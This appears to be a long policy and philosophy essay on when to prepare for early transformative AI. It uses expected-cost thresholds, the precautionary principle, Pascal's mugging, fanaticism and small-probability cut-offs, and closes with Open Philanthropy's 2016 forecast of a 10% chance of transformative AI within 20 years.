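The probability needed to justify a preparation depends on how much it costs and how well it works. Let p be the probability of early transformative AI, L the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, C the cost of preparing, and e the share of the loss that preparation averts. The expected cost is pL without preparation and C + p(1 − e)L with it. Preparing has the lower expected cost when

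p > C/(eL)

Suppose the loss is 1,000, preparing costs 1, and preparation averts 5% of the loss. Preparing is then worthwhile above a threshold probability of 1/(0.05 × 1,000), or 2%. At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is 100 without preparation and 96 with it. At 1%, it is 10 without preparation and 10.5 with it. The ministry's 5% threshold in the first section comes from the same formula, with a cost of 1 million and an averted loss of 20 million.

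In this example, failing to prepare for a jump that happens is 49 times worse than preparing for one that doesn't. Preparing uses 1 and prevents only 50 of the 1,000 loss, because the other 950 would happen anyway. Failing to prepare therefore gives up a net saving of 49, compared with the 1 wasted by preparing needlessly. Comparing 1 with the full 1,000 exaggerates the difference about twentyfold because it ignores how little most preparations achieve.

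The threshold rises quickly as preparation becomes less effective. The cost in the table is always 1 and the loss 1,000.

| Share of the loss averted | Probability above which preparing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% or less | None |

Preparation can also backfire. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of averting 10% of the loss and a 40% chance of adding 5% to it. On average it averts 4%, so the threshold is 2.5%. If the policy would instead add 20% when it backfires, it increases the expected loss by 2%. No probability of early arrival can then justify the policy, and a higher probability strengthens the case against it.

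This is why people who agree about timelines can still disagree about AI policy. Two people may both put the chance of early arrival at 30% but disagree about a licensing law, because one expects the law to prevent accidents and the other expects it to put all advanced AI under the control of two careless companies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They repeat their objection that probabilities of catastrophe from AI have no proper basis, and argue that the other quantities are just as unreliable. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits that people lose when a government restricts AI, and it is unclear whether some policies reduce the risk or increase it. People also disagree about values. Some consider extinction unimaginably bad because it would prevent all future lives. Nobody knows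 how heavily to weigh a violation of the principle that a state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They are right that the formula can't produce a trustworthy answer from guesses, and that a large enough L would favor action at almost any probability. But a decision-maker often needs only rough limits. If she is confident that a plan costs at most 1 and would avert a loss of at least 20, she can act on any probability above 5% without knowing the exact figures. She can't do this if she doesn't know whether the plan helps or harms, and people disagree about whether drastic restrictions on AI would help or harm.

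### What a false alarm costs

A forecaster who warns of a one-in-five chance should expect nothing to happen four times out of five, but her listeners may still hold it against her when nothing does. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because so many people have heard of the scenario *AI 2027*, and he worries that by 2035 the people working on catastrophic risks could have lost much of their influence.

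Lost credibility matters because it makes later preparations less effective. Suppose a false alarm makes people less cooperative, so that the next preparation averts 4.5% of a loss of 1,000 instead of 5%, a difference of 5. If the next danger has a 20% chance of being real, the false alarm adds an expected loss of 0.20 × 5, or 1, which equals the cost of the original preparation. Including this loss raises the threshold in the main example from 2% to about 3.9%. A forecaster can reduce the loss by giving her probability instead of a date, and a government can prepare without saying that the crisis is certain.

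Restrictions also deprive people of the benefits of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan give a historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The American government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, few people would have known they were missing these benefits.

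One reply is that delaying a benefit does less harm than losing it forever. If a pause postpones a new medicine by two years, patients eventually get it, whereas a large enough disaster is permanent. That is true for society as a whole, but not for patients who die during those two years. Restrictions also often last longer than planned. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a strong backlash in many countries because accidents cause local damage. They add that this backlash is generally thought to have severely limited nuclear power's potential.

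Some precautions concentrate power. To keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, a government might allow only a few companies to build it and supervise them closely. Those companies or officials could then abuse their position. Cowen made a related argument in a podcast he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), saying that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. An uncertain risk can still be worth guarding against, but his point about state power belongs in the calculation. Suppose that setting up emergency powers does 1 unit of harm, that they would avert 50 units if dramatic progress came early, and that they have a 1% chance of leading to abuse that does 400 units. Their expected harm is 5 units, so they are justified only if the chance of early arrival is at least 10%, compared with 2% for an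 otherwise identical preparation with no risk of abuse.

A society that worries about future AI may also neglect the harm AI does now. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that fear of extinction distracts people from damage they can already observe, and that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about discrimination, mass surveillance, growing inequality and the decline of the free press than about an AI that escapes human control. If AI develops as they expect, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones.

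Time and money spent on one danger are not available for another, but how much this matters depends on the policy. Rules that protect whistleblowers at AI companies, or require companies to report accidents, help against both present and future harms. A secret government programme to stop superintelligence would do little for someone denied a job by a faulty algorithm. But dismissing long-range forecasts altogether would leave nobody preparing for the events they describe.

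### Can precaution tell us what to do?

The precautionary principle seems to offer a way to act without estimating probabilities. Under its strong form, people who want to do something risky must prove that it is safe, and the government should restrict it even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. A 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, endorsed a version of this. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature suggested that activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects, a rule that would have stopped Gutenberg from introducing his printing press.

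The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Applied to AI, it forbids both releasing a powerful model, since the model might help terrorists, and withholding it, since hospitals and software companies might need it to protect patients and repair security flaws.

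According to Sunstein, people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so a job that AI destroys seems worse than a treatment it never discovers. They trust nature more than new technology, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and react to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is. They also forget that regulation has side effects.

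These habits can also lead people to underestimate a danger. If they judge risks by how easily they can recall examples, they may give too little weight to an event that has never happened. Sunstein himself cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly to real dangers, such as asbestos.

He also doesn't require certainty before a government acts. He accepts that preventing a small chance of disaster can be worth a lot of money, as with spending to prevent terrorist attacks. This fits a weaker form of the principle, which governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains that the strong version drops the limit to serious or irreversible threats and reverses the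 burden of proof.

The case for preparing for early transformative AI needs only the weak version of the precautionary principle. This version doesn't paralyse anyone, because it requires measures to be cost-effective. To judge whether they are, a government must compare the risks of acting with those of waiting, which requires at least a rough probability. Acting and waiting can both cause irreversible damage, since a government that takes permanent control of AI to prevent a catastrophe may cause a different one. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, recommends balancing costs and benefits instead. This handles risks on both sides better than a rule that protects against only one of them.

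### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology because they expect it to change the world the way earlier general-purpose technologies did. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much economic effect. But an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this, so slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse.

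Their remedy is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a government could pay for security testing in hospitals, schools and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and build systems that give early warning of new dangers. Many of these are "no regret" policies, which help whether AI stays normal or becomes superintelligent. In the formula, a measure that pays for itself through ordinary benefits has a net cost of zero or less, so it is worthwhile at any probability of early arrival, and people who disagree about timelines can all support it.

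Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can get powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a single flaw or leak could also affect everyone at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

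One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own categories of resilience does depend on timelines. They recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. If open models bring a benefit of 3 when AI stays normal and a loss of 47 when superintelligence arrives early, they are worthwhile only if the chance of early superintelligence is below 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops unexpectedly, but recommending open models for now still involves a judgement about that chance, even though they refuse to state a probability.

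Their case also depends on having enough time. They concede that safety regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to act in time, though they had seen no example of this in important tasks. Early warning systems and stronger hospital networks take years to build. If AI made several years of progress in one, societies might face the resulting dangers before these defences were ready.

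In reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks justify extraordinary government action, Kapoor and Narayanan defend resilience again but make two further concessions. They concede that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Resilience measures help only if someone carries them out. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They think it could gain only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind the best ones. That time may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, so restriction and resilience can work together.

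The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. Yet its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down the people who defend against attacks. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

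### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of timing an "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in policies that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments required extra safety measures for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers questions, so a model could become more capable without crossing the training threshold. Waiting is also risky because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If a government starts work on a law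 only once the danger is clear, it will usually face that danger for years before the law applies.

The case for waiting depends partly on whether better evidence is coming. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophically misaligned AI in the same category, because research may show whether the risk is real. Ord thinks uncertainty about timelines is different, because it probably won't be resolved until transformative AI arrives, when it will be too late for anything but hasty reactions.

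A rough calculation shows when waiting is better than preparing now. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 10% chance and can spend 1 unit now to avert a loss of 50. Her expected gain is 0.10 × 50 − 1, or 4. If she could instead wait for a completely reliable warning and spend the 1 unit only if it came, her expected gain would be 0.10 × (50 − 1), or 4.9, provided that the preparation still worked equally well. But if waiting reduced the averted loss to below 41, preparing now would be better.

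If the preparation costs 4 instead of 1, preparing now has an expected gain of only 1, and waiting is better unless the delay cuts the averted loss from 50 to below 14. So for the same probability of early arrival, it makes sense to take cheap measures early and demand more evidence before expensive ones. Dismissing early arrival is usually a worse mistake than taking it too seriously when the response is a contingency plan, but not when it is a permanent ban on useful research. Real warnings are unreliable, which makes waiting less attractive than in this example.

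### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against early transformative AI from betting on it. A person or government that hedges gives early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. One that bets acts as if transformative AI will definitely arrive early and neglects everything that would matter if it didn't.

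He thinks that governments, universities and charities should hedge much more. Ministers may hear that experts can't agree on a date and feel free to plan for whichever one they like. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

People who already work on making AI go well may instead take the possibility too seriously. Ord suspects that some of them are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that nobody has a full picture of what they are all working on. Long projects can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.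 If the best long project was worth twice as much as the best short one before that discount, it is still the better choice.

The same reasoning applies to new organisations, research fields and careers, which often achieve little in their first few years. In 2009, for example, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. But Ord also sees a reason to favour work that produces results now. Few people work on AI safety, so each of them can probably achieve more than someone who joins a crowded field later. This advantage sometimes matters more than the chance that a long project will finish too late.

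A funder hedges or bets by how she divides her money. Suppose some projects help only if transformative AI arrives within five years, others help only if it arrives later, and each doubling of the money for either kind does the same amount of good. If she gives early arrival a 20% chance, she should spend 20% of her money on the projects that depend on it. If each doubling does twice as much good when AI arrives early, the best share rises to a third. To justify spending everything on early-arrival projects, she would have to believe the others could do no good.

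The distinction also affects what people should be willing to sacrifice. Ord thinks that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, different political leaders and a very different public mood. Someone who abandons her principles to gain influence over the current leaders, or stakes her reputation on a prediction for 2027, is giving up or risking something she will need if AI takes longer.

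## When is a probability too small to act on?

A government should prepare for early transformative AI when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss averted. This threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows, so however small the probability, a large enough disaster would justify preparing. If human extinction would prevent 10³⁰ future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting it is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, far more than everyone now alive. Readers would have good reason to distrust the case for taking dramatic AI progress seriously if it depended on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

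### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but the stranger can make the threat larger much faster than it becomes less believable. This is because, under common formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer, and a short description can name an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, for example, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

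Going from one arrow to two multiplies the number of victims by about 280 billion. If the extra arrow makes the threat a thousand times less probable, the expected number of deaths is still about 280 million times higher. Someone who maximises expected value would have to pay, and almost all their other decisions would also depend on the least likely scenarios.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the story into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 days for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

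The natural reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Pascal tries this early in the dialogue, giving a one-in-1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres but a much lower chance of getting 20,000. To stop the mugger, though, the probability has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason it might, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of a billion others, so anyone who seems able to should start out very doubtful. This works well against muggers, but it is an assumption about how influence is distributed, and some people, such as heads of nuclear powers, do have that much influence.

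### A thousand reasonable trades

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view behind Pascal's decision. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the view that for any finite gain, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, some larger gain would be better to have at that probability than the smaller gain for certain.

Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how the reasoning behind a sensible choice can also favor a gamble that is almost certain to fail. One charity saves one life for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which is ten lives in expectation. Many people would choose the second. But a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives also saves ten in expectation, and choosing it over the first means letting one person die for an almost nonexistent chance of saving anyone.

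*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is hard to avoid even for someone who doesn't reason in terms of expected value. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but fails slightly more often, and then repeats the offer. Each swap cuts the probability of success by 0.1%, so after 50,000 swaps it is below one in 10²¹. The table uses a 1% cut instead.

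| Swaps | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 500 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |

Each swap seems worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely changes the odds. But someone who accepts every swap trades a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

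If every swap is an improvement and being better is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. More swaps can make the probability as low as anyone likes, so this conclusion is fanaticism. To avoid it, a person has to reject transitivity or say that at least one swap was not an improvement, however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call the second view timidity.

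Timidity is fairly plausible for one's own life, because someone might think that a ten-billionth year adds little, but it is much less plausible for saving other people. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and that under a timid rule, a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number is no better. A first change to the raffle makes a winning ticket save 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time the mechanism fails and the ticket saves only 999. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and reduces the number saved in a failure by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every change looked like an obvious improvement, but under the timid rule the final raffle is no better than the original.

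The same rule makes choices depend on events the chooser can't affect. Suppose people in a distant galaxy have a 9.9% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone on Earth can either save a trillion lives in exactly the cases where that rescue succeeds, or save 1,000 lives in a separate 0.1% of cases. The first option is plainly better, since it saves more lives and is 99 times as likely to work. But if we count both galaxies together, the first option gives a 9.9% chance of saving a trillion and 1,000 lives, and the second gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Under the timid rule, the first option is then no better, though it would have been if the distant rescue had never been planned.

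Fanaticism has problems too. If any chance of a large enough finite reward is better than a guaranteed smaller one, so is any chance of an infinite reward, and a fanatic would give up every finite good for the smallest chance of eternal life. Fanaticism also has trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a prize of 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. A fanatic who maximises expected value would prefer the gamble to any prize she could win from it, so she would want to swap whatever she won for another go.

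### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He admits a critic could reject one of the devil's swaps without much embarrassment, so he relies more on arguments about distant events. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. In some cases, she has to rank two options one way while uncertain about the distant past, even though she knows she would change that ranking whatever she learned.

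He also argues that intuitions about small probabilities are too unreliable to refute fanaticism. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. These results are good evidence that people wrongly ignore risks of 1%, but weaker evidence that it is wrong to ignore a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰, because someone who treats both as zero might be wrong only about the first.

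Another defence of fanatical choices is that they pay off in the long run. Bradley Monton replies that people live only once, and briefly, so they can't repeat an unlikely bet often enough to win. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, and their gambles average out across the world. This averaging works for a one-in-a-million chance that millions of people take independently, but for a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ it would require far more people than will ever live on Earth, so Wilkinson has to appeal to the possibility of an infinite universe.

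The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found a weakness in the argument from distant places, which Kosonen describes in her essay. The argument assumes that people should ignore distant events they can't affect, and that an option is better if it gives better odds of every level of success. These two principles contradict each other for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, such as the St Petersburg gamble. Wilkinson's side can limit the first principle to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, but then it is not obvious why a principle that fails for some gambles should be trusted for the rest.

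### Where to put the cut-off

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had proposed this in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg problem. The rule gives a reason to refuse the mugger, but it needs a threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because such men don't worry about it.

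Any such number is arbitrary. A more serious problem is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, spread evenly over the days. The chance that it arrives on any given day is then about one in 18,000, below Buffon's cut-off. Someone who ignored each day separately would ignore the whole 10%.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. A disaster counts if the outcomes at least as bad as it have a combined probability above the cut-off, even if that probability is divided among many ways or days it could happen. This solves the problem of the separate days. But saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability slightly below the cut-off would still be no better than saving one life with a probability slightly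 above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices of its own or to circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't help.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a cut-off on practical grounds. Nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a decision rule has to tolerate small errors, including rounding a tiny probability down to zero. Wilkinson objects that the rounding rule would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. A defender can reply that vague limits are common, and that nobody concludes a single grain of sand is a heap just because "heap" has no exact limit.

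A very low cut-off would rarely apply to real forecasts, because arguments about future technology are seldom reliable enough to justify a probability below one in a trillion.

### Shrinking estimates that rest on little

Holden Karnofsky proposed distrusting the estimate instead of changing the decision rule. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, a 2011 blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, he treats an estimate of how much good an action would do as a noisy measurement. He argues that we should combine it with what we already know about similar actions, and give it less weight the noisier it is.

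If both her prior expectations and the errors follow a bell curve, the calculation is short. Suppose she expects a typical action to achieve 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and then sees an estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of s. Her adjusted estimate is

X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 is adjusted to 5. The error in a rough guess X may be as large as X itself, in which case the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + X²). A guess of 10 then becomes about 0.1, and a guess of 1,000 about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, a wilder claim with equally poor support deserves less weight, so promising more weakens the mugger's case.

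The result depends on Karnofsky's assumption of a bell curve. Under that assumption, an action ten standard deviations above average has a probability below one in 10²³, so practically no evidence could persuade anyone that they had found one. But a few actions, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done vastly more good than a typical charitable project. If such successes are more common than a bell curve implies, a moderately reliable estimate of an enormous benefit should shrink much less toward the average.

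The adjustment is a good reason to doubt a claim that a particular grant will save 10²⁰ lives. It casts less doubt on a 10% credence in early transformative AI, because someone who reached that figure by raising a starting estimate of 1–3% in proportion to the evidence has already made a similar adjustment. Karnofsky made his own forecasts of transformative AI ten years after he published the method.

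### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman worried about the opposite mistake, assuming that extremes are rarer than they are. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Suppose each doubling in the size of a disaster makes it a quarter as likely. Larger disasters then add less and less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each doubling makes it only half as likely, each doubling adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit.

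In 2009, Weitzman proved a more general result about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. People have to estimate the climate's variability from limited data, and their uncertainty about it fattens the tail of the distribution, making extreme outcomes more probable. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they are, and that this harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In one version, well-being is minus one divided by consumption. If consumption falls from 1 to a half, well-being falls by 1. If it falls to a millionth, well-being falls by about a million, so a one-in-a-million chance of that is as bad as everyone losing half their consumption for certain. With a fat enough tail, the expected loss is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis would justify paying almost any price for protection.

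William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that weighed harm this way would pay an unlimited amount to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing everything, and no society does.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Weitzman accepted that a limit on how bad extinction can be would make the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is, which we can't determine from the data. Beckstead and Thomas would count such a limit as a form of timidity, which has its own drawbacks. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to spend any particular amount on an unlikely disaster, but a better one to check whether a cost-benefit analysis has left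 out the worst outcomes just because they are hard to estimate.

### Reactors, asteroids and AI

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. The puzzles above concern chances of one in a quadrillion or less. Most disagreement about early transformative AI is over whether the chance is nearer 1%, 10%, or higher, and governments routinely spend money on risks below 1%.

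America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and at most one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. NASA estimates that an asteroid at least 140 metres across hits the Earth about once every 20,000 years. In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least that large, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to practise deflecting one.

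| Event | Chance in five years |
|---|---|
| Core damage at a reactor that just meets the benchmark | 0.05% |
| Large early release at a reactor that just meets the benchmark | 0.005% |
| Impact of an asteroid at least 140 metres across | 0.025% |
| Early transformative AI, for someone with a low or moderate credence | 1–10% |

A credence of 1% is 20 times the figure for core damage and 40 times that for an asteroid. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which includes NASA, officially warns governments about an asteroid more than about ten metres across when its chance of impact passes 1%. YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025.

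In some ways, the comparison makes the AI case look stronger than it is. Transformative AI is not itself a disaster. If one early arrival in ten led to a disaster, the five-year chance of that disaster would be 0.1–1%, still above every other figure in the table. The nuclear figures are also for a single reactor. America has more than 90 reactors, and if each only just met the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be nearly 5% in five years.

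Astronomers also have better evidence, because they can count asteroids and craters, whereas a credence in early transformative AI is partly a judgement. But poor evidence makes a probability uncertain, not necessarily small. The reactor figures are somewhat uncertain too. At least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is more than twice the American benchmark.

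The comparison shows that a probability of 1% is not too small to consider, so anyone who wants to leave it out of planning needs a different reason, such as that the available plans are too expensive or wouldn't help. It doesn't show how much to spend on AI, because people know much less about what would make early transformative AI go better than a regulator knows about what a stronger containment building does.

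### The chance of making a difference

Even if the event is fairly likely, one person's chance of changing the outcome may be tiny. Suppose early transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does, and a certain policy would have a 5% chance of preventing that disaster. The policy then has a 0.05% chance of averting a disaster. An official who makes the government one percentage point more likely to adopt it has a one in 200,000 chance of averting a disaster. Someone who gives a little money to a campaign for the policy may have a one in a billion chance.

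Kosonen uses the name "No Difference Argument" for the objection that such chances are too low to count. Her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for focusing on the far future. According to a summary of the paper, she also rejects the No Difference Argument.

One reason to reject Buffon's cut-off is that it can stop a group from doing something that all its members consider worthwhile. If 100 officials could each raise a policy's chance of adoption by one percentage point, together they could make its adoption certain. If the policy had a 5 in 10,000 chance of averting a disaster, the group's chance of averting it would be above the cut-off, but each official's would be below it. If they all ignored their own contributions for that reason, nobody would propose the policy.

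People act on small chances of making a difference in other parts of life, such as voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average voter in the 2008 American presidential election had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding it. If the better president would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote for that candidate would be worth an expected $500 to the country, even without astronomical stakes.

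Seat belts are a less convincing comparison. Wearing one on a single trip is very unlikely to save anyone's life, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used such precautions to defend acting on small probabilities. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but argues that this is because it reduces the much larger risk a driver faces over a lifetime. If she takes 50,000 trips, each with a one-in-five-million chance of an accident in which the belt saves her, her lifetime chance of being saved is about 1%. The case for seat belts therefore doesn't justify a large sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance.

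Adding up chances in this way also shows how work on AI differs from a mugging. The 100 officials together have a chance of 5 in 10,000. If all eight billion people on Earth met Bostrom's mugger, and each had an independent one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a reward, the chance that at least one of them received it would still be less than one in a million.

Some arguments about AI do resemble a mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint because everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting whether humanity survives. The claim is plausible, but the pint seems about as likely to harm the future as to help it, so that chance is no reason to buy it. A donor who has no idea what a campaign will achieve, and supports it only because 10³⁰ lives may be at stake, is in much the same position.

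This problem also affects people with a better idea of what they are doing, because policies can backfire. If the official has a five-in-a-million chance of helping to prevent a disaster and a four-in-a-million chance of helping to cause one, her net benefit is one in a million. Halving the chance of harm would triple that to three in a million, so she may do more good by checking whether the policy works than by arguing that the stakes are high.

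## What have AI companies, funders and governments done about it?

In 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority because it thought transformative AI was too likely to ignore. AI companies later built a similar idea into their safety rules. Governments have mostly left the matter to the companies.

### Open Philanthropy's 10%

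In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Without this forecast, Open Philanthropy would probably still have worked on AI, but with less urgency.

He got little help from surveys. The one he considered most useful had asked leading AI researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most of the researchers had answered without much thought. Their dates might have been too early because of enthusiasm for AI, or too late because they hadn't allowed for the field's rapid growth.

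Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked and looked for ways to achieve them. The list was not obviously long, many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error, whereas people trying to grow meat from stem cells could already name several slow steps they would have to take. Perhaps one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough. Taken together, the researchers' estimates implied a chance of 10% or more.

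He conceded that his advisers were close friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample. Most of his evidence came from private conversations, so he didn't expect outsiders to find it convincing. He also accepted that AI researchers had been far too optimistic at least once before, and that forecasting transformative AI might be entirely futile.

He denied that he was falling for Pascal's mugging. He agreed that being unable to prove a probability is very low is no reason to think it is high. But his investigation could have lowered his estimate, for example if the list of missing abilities had been longer. He also gave other speculative advances, such as stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, a probability of 5% or less.

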